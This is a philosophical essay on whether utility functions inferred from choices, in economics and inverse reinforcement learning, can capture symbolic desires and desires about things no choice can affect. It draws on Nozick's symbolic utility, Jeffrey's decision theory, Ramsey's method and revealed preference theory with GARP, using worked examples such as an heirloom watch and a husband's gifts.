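# Can utility functions inferred from choices represent symbolic and non-behavioural desires?

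## Desires, choices and utility functions

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to options or outcomes, with higher numbers for the preferred ones. Economists infer these functions from people's choices. Similarly, in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), artificial intelligence researchers observe a person's behaviour and infer a reward function, which assigns numbers to states and actions. They assume that the person acts to maximise the sum of these numbers over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Both methods infer what someone wants from what they do, and they work well enough for many wants. For example, someone who keeps buying tea when coffee costs the same probably likes tea better.

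Some desires don't fit well into a utility function inferred from choices. People value some acts and objects for what they symbolize, as they do a wedding ring or a flag. They also want things they could not bring about by any action, such as for a war never to have started. Whether an inferred utility function can represent these desires depends partly on how such functions are defined mathematically.

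### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Philosophers mostly take X and Y to be propositions (that it rains tomorrow, that I own a dog), while economists mostly take them to be bundles of goods. But a ranking of goods leaves out what a person wants them for, even though whether she prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or carve a sculpture.

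Decision theorists ask two things of preferences before they put numbers on them. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the person likes one at least as much as the other. Transitivity requires that someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. If preferences over a finite list of options meet both conditions, there is a function u such that

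u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when the person likes B at least as much as A.

The idea of the proof is to rank the options from worst to best, with ties sharing a place, and then number the places. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 900 represent the same preferences. Economists call such a utility function ordinal. Averaging ordinal utilities is meaningless, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. One gamble gives an even chance of two outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of two outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first gamble. But the outcome with utility 5 is the best of the four, so we can renumber it as 10 without changing their order, and the second gamble then has the higher average, 5 to 3.

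To measure how much someone prefers one thing to another, we need a cardinal utility function, which is usually built using lotteries. The same encyclopedia entry imagines a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a ticket that gives her a trip to Cardiff with some probability and otherwise a trip to Amsterdam, and we adjust the probability until she is indifferent between the ticket and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 3/4, and if we set them at 1 and 5, it gets 4. We can choose the zero point and the unit freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the traveller's answers determine everything else.

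This procedure assumes that she values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 what her preferences must be like for that to hold. Besides Completeness and Transitivity they need two more axioms:

- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
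- **Independence.** If she likes B at least as much as A, then putting B in A's place in a lottery, and leaving the rest alone, never makes the lottery worse for her.

An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. A result of this type, which shows that preferences with a certain structure can be represented by numbers, is called a representation theorem.

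Real people's preferences often lack this structure. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so these preferences together violate Independence, and no assignment of utilities to the sums of money can reproduce them both.

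Even where the axioms hold, the theorem shows only that some set of utility numbers fits a person's preferences, not that the person has anything like those numbers in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grants that the derived utilities need not match an agent's actual desires, but adds that inference to the best explanation seems to favour the view that they do. I would treat this inference cautiously, because the best explanation of a choice depends on which explanations are available, and there are several in the cases below.

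### Ana's watch

Ana owns a watch that belonged to her late father. A dealer offers her an exact replica, down to the scratches on the case, plus $500 in exchange for it. Ana refuses. She doesn't doubt the replica's quality, but she wants to wear the watch her father wore.

She has a symbolic desire, which is a desire for an act or thing because of what it stands for. The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "symbolic utility" for the value an act receives from what it symbolises rather than from what it causes.

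Ana also wants her father's death to have been painless. She was abroad when he died, and nobody has told her how it went. She could ask the nurse, but that would serve her wish to know, and no answer would change how he died. This is a non-behavioural desire, which means it makes no difference to any choice the person could face. Ana may talk about it, and philosophers disagree over whether to treat such talk as more behaviour or as a report from introspection. For now, "choice" means a choice between options with different outcomes, leaving talk aside.

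Symbolic desires often move people to act. Ana's has just cost her $500, so an observer has plenty of behaviour to study, and the difficulty is interpreting it. Her desire about her father's death, by contrast, never moves her to act. Some philosophers hold that to desire something is to be disposed to act for it, and they would call this desire a mere wish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) records that reply for cases such as wanting never to have been born.

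Many desires don't show in behaviour only because no occasion to act on them has arisen. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Most people have never had to act on this desire, but they would if there were a scorpion in the room. Ana's desire about the past is a harder case, because no such occasion could arise.

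### Three questions

We can ask whether any method that turns behaviour into a utility or reward function makes a given desire representable, makes it identifiable, and preserves its content. A desire is representable when some function of the kind the method uses assigns it the right value. It is identifiable when the available behaviour would distinguish that value from the alternatives. Its content is what the person desires, described in the way that matters to them.

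If "keep father's watch" and "take the replica and $500" are separate options, a utility function can easily represent Ana's preference by assigning 1 to keeping the watch and 0 to swapping it. Her refusal to swap shows which option she prefers, but not by how much. The dealer could estimate the difference by raising the offer. If she refuses the replica with $2,000 but accepts it with $5,000, the original is worth between $2,000 and $5,000 more to her than the replica.

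Suppose that Ana would gladly take a free $10, but would refuse any gamble that risked the watch for that $10, however small the risk. Her preferences then violate Continuity, and no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function fits them. The standard reply is that people who claim to have such preferences rarely act on them. If Ana wears the watch while crossing the road to get a $10 note, for example, she has accepted a small chance of losing it. This is a reason to doubt what people say about their own preferences, but it does not show that nobody has preferences like Ana's.

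In the watch case, the utility function fails to capture the content of Ana's desire. The same utilities of 1 and 0 would fit if she distrusted the dealer, expected the original to fetch more at auction, or had promised her brother never to sell it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the general point that preferences are orderings that don't represent why someone holds them. De Font-Reaulx illustrates this with Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. A utility function can give a high number to being vaccinated and another to being free of flu, but it can't represent that she values being vaccinated because she values being free of flu.

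Observing more of Ana's choices would help. Her choices with a trustworthy dealer would test the first story about her, and her choices with a guaranteed resale price would test the second. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, recommend widening the evidence in this way and would also include verbal reports and psychological data. But the wider evidence settles the matter only together with a hypothesis about Ana's reasons, and the two numbers stay the same throughout.

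The pattern reverses for her desire that her father died without pain. In the decision theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965, any proposition can have a desirability, whether or not anyone can make it true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how probable each way is if the proposition holds. So the theory can represent her desire by giving "my father died without pain" its own number, and that proposition is the content of her desire.

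Choices, however, cannot identify it. Write e for the proposition that he died without pain, and suppose that its truth adds a fixed amount k to the desirability of any situation, whatever else is the case. The desirability of an act a is then

Des(a) = V(a) + k · P(e | a),

where V(a) covers everything else Ana cares about and P(e | a) is the probability of a painless death given that she performs a. Provided that her acts are no evidence about how he died, P(e | a) is the same for every act open to her. The last term therefore adds the same amount to each option and drops out of every comparison. An Ana with k = 1 and an Ana with k = 1,000 make all the same choices, and so does an Ana who does not care at all.

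Jeffrey's theory ranks only propositions to which the person gives some probability, so it can represent Ana's desire only while she thinks e might be true. If she learned for certain that her father had suffered, e would drop out of the ranking, though she might well go on wishing it had been true.

### What a preference is, and why it matters

Ana's preference about her father's death can appear in a ranking of propositions but not in a record of her choices. Whether she really has that preference depends on what one takes preferences to be.

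Behaviourism about preference is the view that a preference is only a pattern in choice. A behaviourist would say that Ana has no preference about how her father died, and that two accounts of the watch that predict all the same choices do not really differ.

Mentalism is the view that a preference is a mental state that helps explain choice. A mentalist can say that Ana has a preference about her father's death, and that there is a fact about why she keeps the watch, even if no choice would reveal it.

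The disagreement has practical consequences once a machine acts on the inferred utility function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that IRL and the main methods for training language models on human feedback all assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well, and then optimise for it. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 82% let preferences stand in for values, 87% used some form of utility maximisation, and 79% never defined or described what they meant by values. The 87% is not very surprising, because the sample grew out of four much-cited papers, three of them about training on human feedback, which uses utility maximisation by design. The annotators agreed only about three times in four on whether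 a paper defined values, but even allowing for that, leaving values undefined looks common.

When a system acts on an inferred utility function, the function's omissions and errors affect what it does. Suppose Ana's watch stops, and a household assistant has to choose between a repairer who will replace nearly all the parts for $80 and one who will restore the old ones for $400. If the assistant has attributed her earlier refusal of a replica to distrust of the dealer, it will choose the cheaper repairer. Ana will then get back something close to the replica she turned down, even though the assistant predicted her refusal correctly.

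Such errors become more serious as an AI gains power. De Font-Reaulx argues that the more outcomes an AI can influence, the more of a person's values it has to represent accurately. Ana's desire about her father's death does not raise this problem, because an AI cannot change the past any more than she can. But people also care about things that they cannot influence and an AI might, and their choices may provide very little evidence of what they want in those cases.

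## How an act can be valued for what it symbolises

When Ana refuses the replica and the $500, she ends up with less money and a watch that keeps no better time. Decision theorists usually explain the value of an act by its effects, so they need another account of why refusing is worth $500 to her. Nozick proposed in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991) that an act can take on the value of whatever it stands for, and he developed the idea in his book *The Nature of Rationality* (1993).

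### From the symbol back to the act

Nozick arrived at the idea by considering personal rules. Suppose someone resolves never to eat between meals. Each biscuit then stands for all the biscuits the rule forbids, and she considers the risk of ill health in twenty years when deciding whether to eat this one. This is partly because breaking the rule today is evidence that she will break it again, and makes her more likely to do so. But Nozick believed that the symbolism itself also changes what eating the biscuit is worth to her.

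He found the same pattern in Freud's theory, which explains why neurotic habits persist by what they mean to the patient. A meaning alone can't explain why anyone does anything, so Nozick spelled out what else the explanation needs:

1. The act symbolises some situation M for the person.
2. M has utility for her, positive or negative.
3. She imputes the utility of M back to the act, so that she treats the act as if it had that utility itself.

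Decision theorists already accept the third step for causes. *Summary of Chapter 1, 'How to do things with principles'*, a University of Vermont guide to Nozick's 1993 book, gives the example of a car tune-up, which gets its utility from the car's long and reliable life. If the tune-up might not help, its utility is the average of the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Nozick added that utility can travel back along symbolic links as well as causal ones. Both kinds of link carry the same familiar kind of utility.

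For Ana, M might be staying true to her father. Keeping the watch stands for loyalty to him, which she cares about a great deal, even though keeping it does not cause her to love him and selling it would not make her forget him.

It is less clear how much of M's utility the act receives. Nozick at first treats the act's symbolic utility as equal to M's utility, but later assumes only that it can't be greater and may be less. He allows several types of link between an act and what it symbolises. The act may be an instance of it, as a kind deed is of kindness, or a metaphor may connect them, as with washing one's hands and being rid of guilt. Links can also form a chain, and he leaves open whether longer chains pass on less utility. His theory therefore sets an upper limit on an act's symbolic utility but gives no way to calculate it.

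### How to recognise a symbolic motive

People who act for a symbolic reason often believe they are acting for an effect. Nozick's test is whether they keep doing the act despite strong evidence that it doesn't have that effect. If they do, and they don't value the act for its own sake, its symbolic connection to the supposed effect is probably a large part of their motive. They may even refuse to look at the evidence. Nozick suggested that certain anti-drug measures persist because they symbolise reducing drug use, and that minimum wage laws symbolise helping the poor.

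The minimum wage is an awkward example because economists disagree about its effects, and a voter who has heard of one discouraging study may not believe it. Continuing to support or do something suggests a symbolic motive only when the person accepts that it doesn't work, and even then she may be acting from habit.

Nozick also remarks that a reformer who wants to end a harmful policy may have to offer people another that symbolises the same goal equally well, because they won't give up the symbol otherwise. This suggests a further test, in which an observer offers someone another act with the same meaning and sees whether she switches. Suppose the dealer has acquired a fountain pen that Ana's father carried for thirty years. If Ana refused a perfect copy of the watch but swaps the watch for the pen, she probably wants a tie to her father and has not promised her brother to keep that particular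 object. But the dealer needs a good guess about what the watch means to her to know what to offer.

### The hand-washer

Nozick also set out a rival to his own account. Many symbolic acts express something, so perhaps the symbolic link makes the act a way of expressing an attitude to M, and the utility comes from expressing that attitude rather than being carried over from M. Some political scientists hold this view of voting. On the imputation account, Ana's keeping the watch has some of the utility of being true to her father, whereas on the expressive account she values expressing her love for him by keeping it.

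He tried both accounts on someone who washes his hands to be rid of guilt. Washing always symbolises removing guilt, and being free of guilt is presumably always worth a great deal to the washer. If that utility flows back to the washing, it is unclear why he ever stops. Some compulsive washers hardly ever stop, but others do.

On the expressive account, once he has expressed his wish to be free of guilt, his need to express it again weakens for a while, and other needs, such as hunger, overtake it. A defender of the imputation account can reply that washing relieves the guilt for a time, so there is less left to remove. The defender can also reply that being guilt-free may be worth as much as ever, while the utility of eating rises above it until he has had lunch.

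Both accounts can therefore explain why he stops, by letting some utility vary over time, and Nozick did not insist on either. The puzzle rules out the simplest utility function, which would give "wash hands" one fixed number. It also suggests a way to tell the accounts apart. Suppose the hand-washer writes a long confession, burns it, and feels exactly as guilty as before. He should now wash less if he washes to express himself, but as much as ever if washing gets its utility from that of being guilt-free. We could not tell which account is right from a single wash, since both imply that washing was worth more to him at that moment than anything else he could have done.

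### Decision value

Nozick brought symbolic utility into decision theory by adding it to a formula he had built for a different problem. Decision theorists disagree about how to treat acts that are evidence of a good outcome but do not help to cause it. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) retells one of his examples. Joe knows that his father was either Stu or Tom. Stu died of an inheritable disease genetically linked to an academic bent. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but choosing athletics would be a sign that he is Tom's son and safe from the disease. An evidential decision theorist counts this in favour of athletics. A causal decision theorist ignores it, because Joe's career cannot change who his father was.

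Most people side with the causal theorist about Joe. They are less sure about Newcomb's problem, in which someone can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if he predicted that she would take it alone, and otherwise has left it empty. Schmidtz and Wright use the evidential method to calculate an expected $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. But the closed box's contents are already fixed, so she gets $1,000 more by taking both whether or not it holds the money.

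Nozick noticed that few people follow either argument all the way. Those who take both boxes waver if the open one contains only $1, and those who take one box waver if the open one contains $900,000. He concluded that both arguments have some legitimate force and that a rational person gives weight to each. Once he had a weighted sum, he could add a third term for symbolic utility:

DV(A) = Wc · CEU(A) + We · EEU(A) + Ws · SU(A)

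The terms are as follows.

- **DV(A)** is the decision value of an act A. The person should choose an act whose decision value is at least as high as that of any other.
- **CEU(A)** is its causally expected utility, the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable A would make each of them through its effects. It leaves out whatever A merely indicates.
- **EEU(A)** is its evidentially expected utility, the same average but weighted by the probability of each outcome given that the person does A, whether or not A has any influence on it.
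- **SU(A)** is its symbolic utility.
- **Wc, We and Ws** are the weights that the person gives to the three kinds of consideration. They can differ between people, and between types of decision for the same person.

Nozick applied the formula to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect and cannot make a binding agreement. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

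Suppose one player, Ruth, thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other will cooperate. Her choice has no effect on his, so her causally expected utility is 2/3 · 3 + 1/3 · 0 = 2 if she cooperates and 2/3 · 4 + 1/3 · 1 = 3 if she defects. She also thinks that he reasons much as she does, and that whichever act she chooses, there is a 14/15 chance that he will choose the same one. Her evidentially expected utility is then 14/15 · 3 = 2.8 for cooperating and 1/15 · 4 + 14/15 · 1 = 1.2 for defecting. Cooperating also symbolises being a cooperative person, which gives it a symbolic utility of 4, and defecting has a symbolic utility of 0.

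| Ruth's act | CEU (weight 0.6) | EEU (weight 0.2) | SU (weight 0.2) | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 1.2 + 0.56 + 0.8 = 2.56 |
| Defect | 3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.8 + 0.24 + 0 = 2.04 |

Ruth cooperates, but without the symbolic term defecting would win by 2.04 to 1.76. A different player might reverse the symbolism, since defecting can stand for being rational and unswayed by sentiment. Evidentially expected utility already includes an act's causal effects, so the formula counts them twice unless we restrict its second term to the part that is not causal. Nozick raised this question but did not settle it.

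### What Ruth's choice reveals

Suppose that an observer knows the payoffs, Ruth's beliefs and her weights for causal and evidential considerations. From her cooperation he can infer that

Ws · [SU(cooperate) − SU(defect)] > 0.28,

because 0.28 is the lead that defecting would otherwise have. But he cannot separate the weight from the utility. A weight of 0.2 and a symbolic utility of 4 contribute 0.8 to the value of cooperating, and so do 0.4 and 2, or 0.1 and 8. If these quantities stay the same from game to game, he can watch Ruth play forever without learning whether she gives little weight to a grand symbol or a lot of weight to a modest one. The contribution would also still be 0.8 if cooperating stood for obedience to God.

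Nozick proposed to measure utilities in situations where acts cause outcomes and have no relevant evidential or symbolic connection to them. The observer might find out, for example, how much Ruth would give up for a training course that really would make her more cooperative, and so learn her utility u for being a cooperative person. He still wouldn't know what share t of that utility the symbolic link passes on to the act. The symbolic term is Ws · t · u, so knowing u would let him work out only the product of Ws and t, not the value of each.

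Even the size of the whole term is hard to measure, because what cooperating symbolises may change with the reward for defecting. The obvious method is to keep raising Ruth's reward for defecting alone, as the dealer kept raising the price for Ana. Ruth should start to defect once the reward passes about 5.26, and an observer who found that switching point could work back to the 0.8, but only if cooperating symbolised the same thing at every level of reward. Nozick held that what an act symbolises can depend on all the alternatives and payoffs in the situation, including those of the other player, which was also his answer to people who treat symbolic value as one more feature of the outcome. Cooperating may symbolise more when the reward for defecting is large. He also suggested that in repeated games, cooperating becomes less of a symbol the more often the other player has defected.

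The dealer has the same difficulty. Turning down $50,000 may be a much larger gesture for Ana than turning down $500, so by raising his offer he may change what he is trying to measure.

### Symbols and probabilities

The lottery method of measuring utility assumes that people value a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Nozick wrote in his first lecture that symbolic utilities do not obey such a formula, and in the second, more cautiously, that they may well not. His reason was that a chance of reaching a goal need not symbolise the goal in proportion to how likely success is. For example, a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning a wedding ring doesn't symbolise marriage a tenth as strongly as the ring does.

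Nozick thought that symbolic utility might explain some departures from expected utility, including people's answers to Allais's problem. Many people take a sure $2,400 over a gamble with a slightly higher average payout, but take the riskier option when neither is certain. Nozick suggested that certainty itself has symbolic utility, which could explain both choices. Suppose utility equals dollars. The gamble is then worth 2,409 and the sure sum 2,400, so any bonus for certainty above 9 makes the sure sum better. In the second pair, neither option gets the bonus, and the 33% chance of $2,500, worth 825, beats the 34% chance of $2,400, worth 816.

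The fit would be equally good if the bonus had nothing to do with symbols. Someone may just dread the regret of ending up with nothing after turning down a sure $2,400. The bonus disappears once the same options become parts of larger gambles, which Nozick took as a sign of symbolism, but the dread of regret might fade then too. His example of inflation is more persuasive. People worry more about a rise from 9% to 10% than about a rise from 16% to 17%, because two digits suggest that inflation is out of control. If we counted in base eleven, the line would fall somewhere else.

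Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility*, defends the independence of symbolic utility with a different argument. In a 1926 essay, the philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to measure a person's beliefs and desires together from her choices among bets. His method starts with a proposition he called ethically neutral, meaning that she does not care for its own sake whether it is true. For Ana, "the coin lands heads" is ethically neutral, but "my father died without pain" is not. If she won a bet on the painless death, she would get both the prize and the good news, and an observer could not easily tell how much she valued each.

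The coin does not raise this problem. Suppose Ana prefers a trip to Cardiff to a trip to Amsterdam, but does not mind whether she gets Cardiff on heads and Amsterdam on tails or the other way round. She must then think heads and tails equally likely, so an observer can use her choices between bets on the coin to compare the differences in utility between prizes.

Ramsey had to distinguish ethically neutral propositions from the rest before he could construct expected utility. Cooper argues that propositions which are not ethically neutral resemble symbolic utility, and that symbolic utility is therefore part of the apparatus used to construct expected utility. If so, we can neither reduce it to expected utility nor ignore it. On this view, decision value becomes the central idea of decision theory, and expected utility is an approximation that is good enough when nothing symbolic is at stake.

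The resemblance does not by itself show that symbolic utility has no place on Ramsey's scale. "I am in pain" is not ethically neutral either, and pain need not symbolise anything. Once Ramsey has built the scale with the help of the coin, he can use it to measure outcomes that people care about for their own sake, even though he has to keep such values out of the propositions he bets on while building it. To rule out symbolic utility, one would also need something like Nozick's claim about probabilities.

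### Is it irrational to act on a symbol?

A critic could accept all of this as a description of how people think and still believe that people who act on symbols are making a mistake. For example, men have died in duels to maintain their honour. Nozick grants that we tend to call it irrational to give an act the utility of something it merely symbolises, and that conflicts can quickly turn violent when they start to involve symbols, because the symbols raise the stakes.

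Nozick begins his reply with ethics. Immanuel Kant imagined a kingdom of ends, a community of free and rational beings who make the moral law for themselves. A member would behave well, so behaving well can stand for being a member, even though it doesn't make anyone a permanent one. Nozick thinks such meanings become part of a person's reason for acting ethically. He then asks what we would want if nothing meant anything beyond itself. We might still want comfort, security and wealth, though people want even these partly for what they symbolise, such as a mother's care or independence from one's parents.

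As Nozick admits, the point about ethics depends on people caring about what good conduct symbolises. It also gives them an oddly indirect motive, since the usual reason to pull someone out of a river is that they would otherwise drown. I find the point about richness more convincing as a defence of symbols in general, though it doesn't establish whether any particular symbol is worth what people give up for it.

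Adams (1997) gives a more direct defence in *Symbolic Value*. In June 1940 the German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, whom the Nazis later executed for his part in a conspiracy to kill Hitler, was in a café when a loudspeaker announced the surrender of France. The other customers leapt up and sang. Bonhoeffer gave the Nazi salute and whispered to his friend to do the same, because they would now have to run risks for very different things. Adams does not say that Bonhoeffer should have refused to salute, but thinks that refusing would also have been admirable, even if it was unlikely to do any good. He argues that symbolic acts are a way of being for what we love and against what we hate, and that wanting ways to do this is part of loving and hating. People who love the good therefore have a reason to express that love.

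This answers the critic better, because nobody has to pretend that the act achieves what it stands for. A man who keeps his arm down in the café knows that he has not weakened the German army. The charge of irrationality is much more plausible against someone who believes that washing his hands has removed his guilt. Nozick advises keeping track of which connections are symbolic and never unknowingly treating them as causal. He thinks many of the harmful ones lose their influence when we learn where they came from, whereas a romantic gesture can keep its symbolic value even then.

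The consequences of a symbolic act can still be too bad to justify it. Adams says that it would be selfish always to put the expressive value of one's life before the consequences, and that Bonhoeffer would have been irresponsible to refuse to salute if saluting had given him a unique chance to assure the overthrow of the regime. Nozick expects a rational person to look for another symbol that is almost as satisfying and does less harm, but he denies that symbolic meaning must always come second. Rescuing a trapped miner is a hard case because the rescue symbolises concern for a known person in danger, but the mine might save more lives by spending the same money on preventing accidents.

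An economist who regards every symbolic choice as a mistake will want to correct for such choices when estimating what people want, and will count Ana's refusal as a $500 error. If Adams is right, Ana made no error, and the corrected utility function would misdescribe her.

Symbols may even allow some desires about the past to affect choices. Nozick observes that people can achieve symbolically what they cannot bring about. Ana can't make her father's death painless, but she might give $200 to a hospice in his name, and the gift might stand for the gentle death she hopes he had. Her desire would then affect a choice, so it would not be strictly non-behavioural. But an observer would be unlikely to infer this desire from the gift, since most people who give money to a hospice want to help its patients.

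## How choices are turned into a utility function

Economists predicting the effects of a tax usually can't ask everyone what they want, but they often have records of what people bought and at what prices. Revealed preference theory is a way to turn these records into a utility function. If someone buys one thing when she could have bought another, the economist infers that she prefers the one she bought.

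Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference theory in 1938. By then, economists had largely stopped trying to measure pleasure and used rankings instead, but Samuelson wanted to go further. Beck (2024) explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that he thought economics had shaky foundations as long as it relied on something nobody could observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his proposal to "start anew" by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis".

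Samuelson set out to rid economics of utility by replacing assumptions about the mind with a restriction on purchases. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded a second, she should never buy the second when she could have afforded the first. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) describes how later economists developed this "weak axiom". In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains of purchases, so that someone who reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C must not reveal one for C over A. Both men assumed that the economist knew what the shopper would buy at every possible set of prices. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases, provided they meet a condition that Hal Varian named the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, in 1982.

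### From a shopping record to a utility function

Suppose an economist has a list of one shopper's purchases. On occasion t the prices were pₜ and she bought the basket xₜ. Each of these contains one number for every good, and pₜ · xₜ is what the basket cost. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, define two relations between baskets:

- **xₜ R xₛ** (xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ) if pₜ · xₜ ≥ pₜ · xₛ. She bought xₜ when xₛ cost no more.
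- **xₜ P xₛ** (xₜ is strictly revealed preferred to xₛ) if pₜ · xₜ > pₜ · xₛ. She bought xₜ when xₛ cost less, so she could have had everything in xₛ and something extra.

GARP forbids any cycle that contains a strict step. If x₁ R x₂, x₂ R x₃ and so on up to xₖ, then xₖ P x₁ must be false.

By Afriat's theorem, a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function reproduces it. A function reproduces the list if, on every occasion, it gives the basket the buyer chose at least as much utility as any other basket that cost no more. "Strictly increasing" means that adding to a basket always raises its utility, and "concave" means, roughly, that further units of a good never add more utility than earlier ones.

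Half of the theorem is easy to prove. If such a function exists, each R step leads from one basket to another with no more utility, and a P step leads to one with less. A forbidden cycle would therefore make a basket better than itself. To prove the other half, Afriat showed that GARP lets the economist find a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each occasion, such that for every pair of occasions

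uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ · (pₜ · xₛ − pₜ · xₜ).

Demuynck and Hjertstrand interpret uₜ as the utility of the basket she bought on occasion t, and λₜ as the utility of an extra dollar on that occasion. Each occasion then gives an estimate of how good any basket x could be, and the economist takes the lowest:

U(x) = the minimum, over all t, of uₜ + λₜ · (pₜ · x − pₜ · xₜ).

Suppose Mei buys roses and truffles for herself. One week a rose costs $1 and a truffle $2, and she buys 4 roses and 1 truffle. The next week the prices are the other way round, and she buys 1 rose and 4 truffles. She spends $6 each week, and the other week's basket would have cost her $9, so she reveals no preference between the two baskets and satisfies GARP. Setting both u's to 6 and both λ's to 1, and writing r for roses and t for truffles, gives

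U = the smaller of r + 2t and 2r + t.

She could not afford any basket with r + 2t above 6 in the first week, so no basket within her budget had more utility than the one she bought. The same reasoning applies to 2r + t in the second week.

But if we raise the second u to 8, we get another function, the smaller of r + 2t and 2r + t + 2, which fits her purchases equally well. The first function gives both baskets a utility of 6, whereas the second gives 6 to the basket with more roses and 8 to the one with more truffles. If we raise the first u instead, the basket with more roses gets the higher utility. So we can't tell from Mei's purchases which basket she prefers, although the economist might find out by letting her choose one of them for free.

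Afriat's construction ranks baskets described by the goods on the economist's list. The economist also supplies part of the ranking's shape. Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out that economists can never test continuity or concavity with shopping data at fixed prices, because any purchases that fit a utility function without these properties also fit one with them, provided the shopper would always prefer some slightly different basket.

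The ranking omits why Mei wants truffles, whom they are for, and their prices, which affect how many she can afford but not how much she likes them. If the only goods listed are watches and dollars, Ana chose one watch and $0 over one watch and $500, and no strictly increasing utility function can reproduce that choice.

### The dearer gift

Hugo brings his wife a present every week and always gives the more expensive of two goods to show his devotion. He has $6 to spend on roses or truffles.

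| Price of a rose | Price of a truffle | Hugo buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2 | 3 truffles | $6 | $3 |
| $2 | $1 | 3 roses | $6 | $3 |

In the first week, roses cost $1 and truffles $2, and he buys three truffles and no roses. In the second, roses cost $2 and truffles $1, and he buys three roses and no truffles. Each week he spends $6 when the other gift would have cost $3, so he strictly reveals a preference for three truffles over three roses, and then for three roses over three truffles. This violates GARP and even Samuelson's weak axiom. He could have bought six roses in the first week, so a strictly increasing utility function that reproduced his choice would have to give three truffles at least as much utility as six roses, and therefore more than three roses. His second purchase requires three roses to have more utility than three truffles.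 A function that gives every basket the same utility does fit the data, but as Dziewulski and colleagues note, it fits any purchases.

Yet Hugo wanted the same thing in both weeks. An economist can't tell from the violation alone whether his tastes changed, he made a mistake, or the list of goods left out something he cares about. Redescribing the options as "the more expensive gift" and "the cheaper gift" would make his choices consistent, but the economist would have to decide beforehand what matters to Hugo.

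Economists can also measure how serious a violation is. Using a method Afriat proposed in 1973, they shrink the budget in each comparison until the cycle disappears, and interpret the shrinkage as waste. Hugo's $6 has to shrink to $3, so by this measure he could be wasting half his money. That would be correct if he were buying roses and truffles for their own sake, which he is not doing.

A customer like Hugo may also pass the test. Suppose the economist observes him only when truffles cost more than roses. He buys three truffles at prices (1, 2) and two at prices (1, 3). These purchases satisfy GARP, and the function r + 4t reproduces them. The function implies that Hugo has a strong taste for truffles and will buy six of them at prices (2, 1), but he will actually buy three roses. GARP tests whether some ranking of the listed goods fits the purchases observed so far, so a customer with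 a symbolic desire can pass or fail depending on which prices the economist observes.

### Economics without psychology

Many economists would be untroubled by the absence of devotion from Hugo's utility function. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend an especially strict version of this attitude in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011). Dietrich and List attribute three claims to them:

- Economists should test their theories only against evidence about choices.
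- Two theories that imply the same choices are equivalent.
- An economic theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function.

The second claim implies that explaining Ana's refusal by loyalty to her father would be the same as explaining it by distrust of the dealer if no choice could distinguish the two.

One attraction of this position is that economists mostly have choice data, and if a preference is just a pattern in choice, they can get from the data to the preference without further inference. Beck reports that the philosopher Johanna Thoma also credits the position with letting economics keep a clear boundary with psychology, avoid relying on disputed accounts of how people decide, and apply to agents who decide in very different ways. Beck replies that one can keep all these advantages and still believe that preferences are mental states, by identifying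 a preference by what it does (combining with beliefs to produce choices) and leaving open what it is made of. This seems right, so the position's main remaining attraction is that it avoids the further inference.

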